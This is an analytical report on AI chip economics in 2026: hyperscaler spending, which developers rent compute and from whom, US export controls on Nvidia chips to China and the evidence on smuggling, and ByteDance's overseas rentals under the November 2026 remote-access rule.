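The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Not all of this spending goes to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion was for its cloud business, and much of the rest was presumably for warehouses and deliveries. Chips are also only part of the cost of a data center. Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centers.

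Rich buyers can reserve chips before they are made. Google ordered its 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, months before Nvidia began selling them in quantity, and by January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Alphabet's commitments now extend far beyond chips. At the end of September 2026, it had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Some of these commitments extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Suppliers of memory, servers and electricity have good reason to expand for a customer this large before serving smaller ones.

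Large buyers also pay lower prices, but the effect is modest. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. Epoch AI works out what this means for chip counts with a short formula, where *d* is the discount and *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market:

Chips per dollar, relative to the average price = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the average price is 95% of the full price, so a dollar buys them about 6% more chips than the average price implies. With a 5% discount, it buys them about 3% more.

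The companies also rent out part of what they build. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion. Developers are spending more on compute, and OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to other developers' models. SemiAnalysis considers this a large advantage over smaller cloud companies, because the leading models bring in most of the revenue in that market. Meta has no cloud division, so it has to recover the cost of its chips mainly through advertising.

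Supply delays can limit these companies even when they have the money to expand. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

### Who uses the chips

The largest users of AI chips are mostly tenants, like OpenAI and Anthropic, or laboratories that share a parent company's chips with the rest of its business. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover five of them:

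| Developer | H100e used (millions) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If chips take about three months to install, about 16 million were running worldwide, and the developers used 38% of that capacity.

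Estimates such as the DeepMind figure involve a lot of guesswork. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's research and models use 35% of that half, mostly through business customers who use Gemini, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's share of the working fleet would then be 46% (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%), but anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

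Even Google has agreed to rent chips. It will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 of them, presumably Nvidia Blackwells. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the price of three-year contracts in August 2025 and more than four times the likely cost of Google's own TPUs. A shorter contract may explain part of the difference, but Google has the cheapest chips in the industry and would be unlikely to pay so much if it could get enough of them.

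Anthropic has made a larger deal with the same owner, SpaceX. It pays $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Over a year, that is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

### Competition and control

Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes for customers with Google's own laboratory, DeepMind. When chips are scarce, Google could favour DeepMind, but it would lose rental income. Its interests are mixed, because its parent company, Alphabet, also owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have less reason to withhold chips from the AI companies that rent from them, since their own laboratories appear less advanced.

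The largest customers can choose among several suppliers. OpenAI started with Microsoft and has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. The suppliers need these customers too: OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Anthropic may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst quoted by Network World, warns that a few suppliers can influence prices, terms and availability when customers have no alternative. This applies much more to small companies and universities, which can't order years ahead. Long contracts already tie up much of the supply, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes largely to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

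University researchers have little chance of matching such bids. In testimony to Congress that Brookings published, Kyle Chan called for a broader public programme to give them large-scale compute, because existing federal support is fragmented.

Concentrated ownership would also make frontier AI development easier to restrain or direct. The US government could regulate most of the world's AI compute by setting rules for five companies under its jurisdiction. For example, it could require them to report very large training runs or refuse certain customers. The companies could also adopt such rules themselves.

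This kind of control has three limits. The first is that a single training run needs only a small part of the world's chips. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for three months, and CoreWeave alone owns five times that many. Rules for the five hyperscalers would also have to cover CoreWeave, SpaceX and any other owner of that size.

Contracts also limit an owner's control over its chips. Cloud agreements for AI chips typically run for five years, during which the tenant decides what to train. An owner has more influence over the next expansion than over chips it has already rented out. Google and Meta are exceptions because they both own chips and develop AI. Their managers can move chips from advertising to AI research, or back, without outside approval.

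The owners' incentives are the third limit. Alphabet has to honour much of its $1.08 trillion in commitments whether or not demand for AI keeps growing. A company in that position loses a great deal if frontier development slows, so the owners seem unlikely to restrain themselves without pressure from governments or investors.

### Strength or weakness

Chan told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage if AI were only a matter of compute, and he cited the hyperscalers' spending plans. Concentration arguably helped create that advantage. Companies with large profits could order chips before AI revenue could cover the cost, and taxpayers did not have to finance the expansion. The five also compete with one another, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic some choice of supplier.

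The national total would be the same if fifty American companies owned these chips, so concentration is a strength only if it made the total larger. The discount on Nvidia chips is too small to show that it did. Google's TPU is better evidence, because few companies could use enough chips to justify designing their own, and Google saves a lot by doing so. The ability to spend ahead of demand probably mattered most, although nobody can know how much a more divided industry would have built.

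Concentration also means that a few boards of directors are all betting on demand for AI. If that demand disappoints, their companies would cut their orders at about the same time, and the country's growth in compute would slow.

This spending has already used up most of their spare cash. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, Fitzgerald calculates, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative for all but Microsoft. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending came to 121% of the cash from its operations, and that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Alphabet still reported a profit because its accounts spread the cost of servers over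 about six years. Unimpressed investors sent its shares down by more than 10% in after-hours trading, and Amazon's also dropped, as Herrera reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026).

Debt is a greater threat to the growth of American computing power than to the five companies' share of it. If money ran short, CoreWeave and the independent developers might have to cut back first, because they depend even more on outside investors.

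New owners could reduce the five companies' share more directly. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, more than Oracle had at the end of 2025. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own rather than rent, and Broadcom's chief executive has mentioned one gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Nvidia encourages new owners by investing in smaller cloud companies, so that it does not depend on a few powerful buyers. In the quarter ending in January 2026, its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers.

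So far these changes are small compared with the world's total AI compute. If that total triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 60 million H100e. Anthropic's TPUs and SpaceX's mid-2026 fleet would each be a little over 2% of that. The five companies' share could fall by a few percentage points, but they would still own most of the total.

The balance between the companies that own AI chips and those that use them may change faster. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Quadrupling it every year would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending annually,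 even with chips getting cheaper.

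## Nvidia's chips in China: export controls, permitted sales and smuggling

Before the United States restricted exports of AI chips, Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the quarter ending in October 2026, licensed sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue. American export controls explain most of that fall. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also limited purchases that the United States would have allowed, and smugglers have brought in chips that American rules forbid.

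### From the A100 to the H200

The first rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in October 2022, required a licence for any chip that reached both of two limits. The first limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit mode, where it is twice as fast on numbers half as long. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips.

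Since the controls covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing down only the links. Its A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was an H100 with links of 400 instead of 900, and it kept the H100's full speed on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips whose TPP was more than three times the limit.

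The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on links and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, buyers could have linked many small chips that were each below the TPP limit. In practice, a large data center chip now needed a TPP below 2,400 to be sold freely to China. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

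The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it poor for training. But the new rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 can read 4.0 trillion bytes a second from its memory, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion. It is therefore still good for generating text.

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence. Nvidia had made the chip for the Chinese market, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments, according to Alpha Spread, an investor site. The administration reversed its decision in July. Officials then said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but they had published no regulation to that effect by late August, Nvidia said on an earnings call quoted by VectorShift. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's estimate that it could ship $2–5 billion worth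 of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, though Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast.

By then the Chinese government was also hindering Nvidia's sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. McGuire thought this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips.

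In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers. He declined to allow the B30A, the slower version of the B300. From January 2026 the Commerce Department individually reviewed applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, but the B300 exceeds the first, with a TPP of about 40,000 even in 8-bit mode.

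TSMC makes the H200s in Taiwan, but they pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff on them. Officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | Sales to China |
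|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from its release |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Under licence since January 2026 |

On paper, the H200 decision let approved Chinese companies buy a chip that matched the arithmetic speed of the H800, which they had lost access to, and had faster links and memory. But American companies had since moved on to the B300, so the H200 was no longer close to the best chip available.

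### What Nvidia sold in 2026

Sales of the H200 began slowly. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the number shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1% (less than $0.9 billion) of its $89 billion data center revenue in the quarter to late July.

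In the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China, out of $107.6 billion in reported data center revenue. Sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 per chip, that would be 110,000 to 130,000 H200s, or about the same number of H100e. If all of them had reached the mainland, they would have added about 6% to the roughly 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025.

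Many of the chips probably didn't arrive, because buyers also needed permission from the Chinese government. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, only about 50,000 chips had arrived by this route.

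Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting import approval from China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Releasing them would increase China's compute by nearly a third. The figure is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since $3.3 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $5,500 per chip. Nvidia or its suppliers may still have owned most of the chips, or buyers may have obtained them through resellers in other countries. The two sources may also have been wrong. Nvidia's revenue seems the better guide to what it has sold, because the company is legally accountable to investors for that figure.

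Colette Kress, who briefly ran Nvidia in November 2026, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She gave no reason. One possible explanation is China's import restrictions. Another is that Nvidia earns less on these chips than on its newer ones and already has more demand than it can meet. Nvidia's forecasts in May and August had also assumed no such revenue from China, yet the company went on to sell $2.4 billion worth. Kress's statement is stronger evidence than a forecast, though the halt may not be permanent.

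Chinese companies have also tried to buy large numbers of a weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful office computers that Nvidia can legally sell to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), and all Chinese orders together exceeded 6 million cards, or almost $70 billion. Nvidia can fill only a small share of these orders. One source told Reuters to expect 5–10%, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report of 1%.

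The orders probably overstate real demand, because a buyer who expects to receive only a tenth of an order has a reason to order more than it needs. Each card would also add less computing power than an H100. Under the 2023 limits, a workstation card can be exported to China freely only if its TPP is below 4,800, which is 0.3 H100e. Filling 10% of the orders would therefore add at most 180,000 H100e, and filling 1% at most 18,000.

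Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that American restrictions cut the company's share of China's market for AI data center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 55% for 2025. Huang's description fits the months when H20 sales had stopped, but not 2025 as a whole.

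### The evidence on smuggling

Black-market prices show how scarce Nvidia's chips are in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can import legally, cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Smugglers evidently cannot bring in enough chips to meet demand, or competition between them would have lowered these prices.

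Even so, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.4 million H100e, about twice Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. Much of their evidence comes from private sources and data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the full estimate. They have published the part that comes from trade statistics.

China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this difference could exist without any smuggling, because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and later to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can legally ship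 to China. The difference shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips.

The prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000–450,000 per unit. Ordinary servers cost far less, and the average includes them, so most of the money must have gone on AI servers. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States. SemiAnalysis puts the shipments' total value for 2026 at $11 billion or more, compared with about $3 billion over two years for the earlier discrepancy that Juniewicz found in Malaysia's trade with China.

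Some of those AI servers could be legal. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan, or $300,000, in late 2025, not far below the average price in the trade statistics. Nvidia sold China at most $3.3 billion of licensed H200s by late October. If the $11 billion includes all of them, they account for about 30% of it, or somewhat more after adding the cost of the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis believes the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips, but licensed H200s pass through the United States legally, so that route alone is weak evidence of smuggling.

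At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy roughly 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. That is 220,000 H100e if they are all H200s, or about 550,000 if they are all B300s. Added to Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025, the lower figure gives 880,000 and the higher gives 1.2 million, which is close to the SemiAnalysis estimate. The two organizations' estimates are therefore compatible if most of the chips smuggled in 2026 were newer models such as the B300. Their agreement is only modest support for either estimate, because analysts at both organizations have relied partly on trade data.

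Suppliers have recently become more cautious. SemiAnalysis cites a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Fear of smuggling may be one reason. Another is a November 2026 rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad and so removes some of the region's legal customers.

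### Megaspeed and the hearings in Congress

Much of the political attention has gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an investigation into whether Megaspeed helped smuggle them into China. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security before reinstating him on November 23.

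Members of the House questioned Huang behind closed doors on December 1. In his opening statement, he said it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had not broken American law, according to Combs (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*. He also denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang, as CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reports. The Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

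Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties asked about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, cited reports that advanced American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies, and that Chinese developers were remotely using others located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026). Huang had said publicly in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

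The two practices Scott mentioned have different legal consequences. A company in Singapore could legally buy Nvidia chips and, until November 2026, rent them to Chinese customers, but sending the chips to China without a licence was a crime. Investigators have to show where Megaspeed's chips physically went to prove smuggling, and to prove wrongdoing by Nvidia they would also have to show what its managers knew. The personal relationship is relevant to what the managers knew but not to the number of chips in China, for which the trade statistics remain more useful than the hearings.

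### The case for controls

McGuire argues that computing power is America's only clear advantage in AI, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The computing power needed for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a shortage of chips should become more harmful over time. He concludes that selling chips to China would give up that advantage for a small part of Nvidia's business.

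He illustrates this with a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. They would be only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces that year, but would give China more than its own factories could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. He makes generous assumptions about Chinese production, including 2 million Huawei chips in 2027. Even if each of those were as fast as an Ascend 910C, they would total about 1.5 million H100e (2 million × 0.76), half as much as the H200s. The imports would also provide one and a half times as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

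McGuire also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the H200s equally, each would get 750,000. Any one of them could then build a single data center almost three times as large as xAI's Colossus was when he wrote. No Chinese developer is known to have assembled that many chips in one place.

Anthropic has argued for stricter limits since at least April 2025, when it commented on a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries. It wanted the government to lower the number of chips that customers in many of those countries could buy without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement against smuggling. The Trump administration dropped the rule the following month. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from tighter controls, and Nvidia would benefit from looser ones.

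The H200 decision has not had the effect McGuire feared, since Nvidia sold perhaps 4% of the 3 million chips in his scenario. American policy had little to do with this. Approved buyers were ready to take more, but Chinese officials stopped them, so the events of 2026 only partly tested his warning. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and the Chinese government lets them in, China would receive a fifth of the chips in his scenario within weeks.

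There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. These developers have ordered millions of workstation cards as a substitute for data center chips and pay three times last year's price for H200 servers. DeepSeek's researchers have repeatedly said that access to computing power is their greatest constraint. Smuggling weakens the controls, but even the SemiAnalysis estimate of smuggling over several years is less than half of the 3 million H200s that McGuire imagined for one year of legal sales.

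It is less clear how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, since Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in computing power suggests. Supporters of the controls can plausibly argue that Chinese models would be closer still with more chips, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls.

### The case against controls

Huang has long argued that leaving the Chinese market to others is "a disservice to our country". His best argument is that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to adapt their programs to Huawei's. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to another maker's chips takes a lot of work. Once Chinese developers have done that work, they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Huawei also gets a large home market without its strongest competitor, and can use the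 profits to improve its chips and later sell them abroad. The United States would then have lost both the revenue and the influence it had while China needed American chips.

Losing sales in China has done Nvidia little harm so far. Its total revenue more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, with almost nothing from China. In August the company expected to grow by about 70% in its next financial year, while its customers' forecasts implied a doubling, and it attributed the difference to limited supply. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, chips that don't go to China go to other customers, often at a higher profit. Nvidia did suffer a real loss in 2025, a $4.5 billion charge, because policy changed suddenly after it had already made the chips. The Chinese market would matter much more if demand elsewhere fell.

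The argument about Huawei has more support, since Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power after the H20 sales stopped. But looser American rules could not have restored Nvidia's old position, because the Chinese government kept protecting Huawei from competition after the United States let Nvidia sell in China again. In July 2026 officials told companies to use domestic chips first for inference and offered them a limited number of H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in total according to the technology publication The Information.

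Critics of the controls can argue that American policy caused this protection, and it probably did strengthen the Chinese government's resolve. Chinese companies lost access to the A100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. After three such interruptions, a sensible buyer would want a domestic supplier even if its chips were worse. Kok and colleagues report that the latest restrictions are strengthening the government's resolve again. But some protection would have been likely anyway, because China had set targets for making more of its own chips years before the first controls.

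A protected market also helps Huawei only to the extent that it can produce chips. American controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit its output, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. So far, the controls on Nvidia have left much Chinese demand unmet rather than shifting it to Huawei. Huawei's profits from these years could still help it expand later, and two years of evidence is too little to rule that out.

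The July instructions are the biggest problem for Huang's claim about influence. If Chinese companies use American chips only where domestic ones are inadequate, Huawei keeps most of the market and developers there still write software for its chips. China then gets the computing power it most needs for training without becoming much more dependent on Nvidia. McGuire's view that China refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic has also become less convincing, because Chinese officials kept restricting imports after the United States offered a chip six times as fast. The simpler explanation for both refusals is that officials want to reserve customers for Huawei, though they may be holding out for Blackwell chips.

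## ByteDance: renting computing power outside China

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, develops AI with Nvidia chips that it is not allowed to bring into China. It rents the chips from data center owners in other countries and uses them over a network, which is called remote access. Kok and colleagues cite a Hutong Research estimate that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Large rentals of this kind were legal without a licence until November 19, 2026, when the United States began to require one.

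### How renting gets around an import ban

The data center owner buys and keeps the chips. ByteDance's engineers connect from wherever they work, upload their programs and training data, and download the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, is a file of about one terabyte. At one gigabit a second, it would reach Beijing in a little over two hours.

American export rules didn't prevent ByteDance from renting computing power outside China because they applied to hardware. A supplier needed a licence to ship advanced chips to ByteDance, or to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, since the rules depend on where the parent company has its headquarters. But in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, concluded that its rules did not cover cloud computing. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the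 law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, training AI for certain military or intelligence purposes already required a licence.

Renting also gave ByteDance access to better chips than the H200s it could buy under licence. A tenant in Norway or Malaysia could use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without needing permission from the American or the Chinese government. But the tenant depends on a contract and on the laws of at least two foreign countries. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, so work that uses Chinese users' records is harder to move.

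### What ByteDance rents

ByteDance is private and does not publish accounts as a listed company would, so most evidence of its spending abroad comes from individual deals. Under one deal, it uses more than 2,000 B200s at Nscale's data center in Norway. In Malaysia, bankers were arranging a $480 million loan to pay for Nvidia chips at a data center that would serve ByteDance. At about $15,000 per H100e, the price in Google's 2024 order for GB200s, the loan would buy 32,000 H100e. The data center could hold more, because lenders usually finance only part of a project.

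Nscale is a cloud company with many customers, while the Malaysian project depends on borrowing against the expected rent from one large tenant. Malaysia attracts such projects with fairly cheap land and electricity, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026). It also cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models in Southeast Asia.

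Renting 100,000 H100e would cost about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per H100e-hour, roughly the price of a three-year contract after the increase in early 2026.

Researchers Pilz and Khan project that Seed, the ByteDance team that builds its AI models, will have computing power equivalent to about 350,000 Nvidia B300 chips, the most of any Chinese developer. This equals about 875,000 H100 chips, less than Meta's AI laboratory used at the end of 2025. Renting all of it at $2 an hour per H100 equivalent would cost about $15 billion a year, but ByteDance also owns chips in China.

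Their 80% interval runs from 180,000 to 690,000 B300e, so they see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside that range. Seed's first place is therefore less certain than a ranking suggests. It is still plausible, because ByteDance has an American licence to buy H200s, access to chips abroad, and far more advertising income than independent developers such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent have similar advantages, but Alibaba has to share its chips with the many outside customers of its cloud business, the largest in China.

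### How much Chinese firms rent together

Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese firms use about 670,000 B300e abroad, roughly a third of all the compute they can access. A separate IFP forecast, which the South China Morning Post reported in October 2026, put the amount abroad at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports IFP's overall totals as 4.6 million H100e for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, including Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity.

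| Forecast | Abroad, in H100e | Abroad, in B300e | Share of Chinese firms' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | 1.7 million | 670,000 | about 33% |
| IFP, 2026 | 1.0 million | 400,000 | 22% |
| IFP, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 32% |

In a common unit, the Pilz and Khan figure lies between IFP's two figures. The conversion can't be the reason it is higher than IFP's figure for 2026, because the two would match only if a B300 were worth 1.5 H100s, and a B300 is worth at least 2.5 by every common measure of arithmetic speed.

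Timing explains the gap better. IFP expected rented compute to grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at that pace it would pass 1.7 million H100e around the middle of 2027, so a six-month difference in the date would account for the whole gap. The forecasters may also have distinguished differently between capacity that Chinese firms have contracted for and capacity that is already running. They agree more closely on the overall total. If 670,000 B300e is a third of the total, the total is about 5 million H100e, close to IFP's 4.6 million for 2026.

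IFP also forecast that Chinese firms would rely heavily on foreign data centers for new computing power. It expected them to gain 4.2 million H100e in 2027, including 1.8 million (43%) abroad. IFP made this forecast before the new American rule, so the 2027 figure is an estimate of what Chinese firms might have gained without the rule.

### The rule of November 2026

American officials had been considering a restriction for months. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips, after the release of Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Nvidia acted before the government did, and in early November its partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

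BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

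Under the main provision, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on each application individually. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could support weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks.

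"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. A B300 has a TPP of about 40,000 in 8-bit mode and 60,000 in 4-bit mode (15,000 trillion operations a second × 4). The higher figure counts, so 200 B300s reach the limit. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* supports the 60,000 figure. It describes the B30A as half as powerful as a B300 and more than 12 times as powerful as an H20, which implies a TPP above about 57,000 for the B300 (2 × 12 × 2,368).

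| Chip | TPP | Chips that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks are enough to exceed the limit. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

A company below the limit could still do useful work, but it could not train a leading model. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take about six months to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and more than 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

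The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data center in Thailand that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold to ByteDance.

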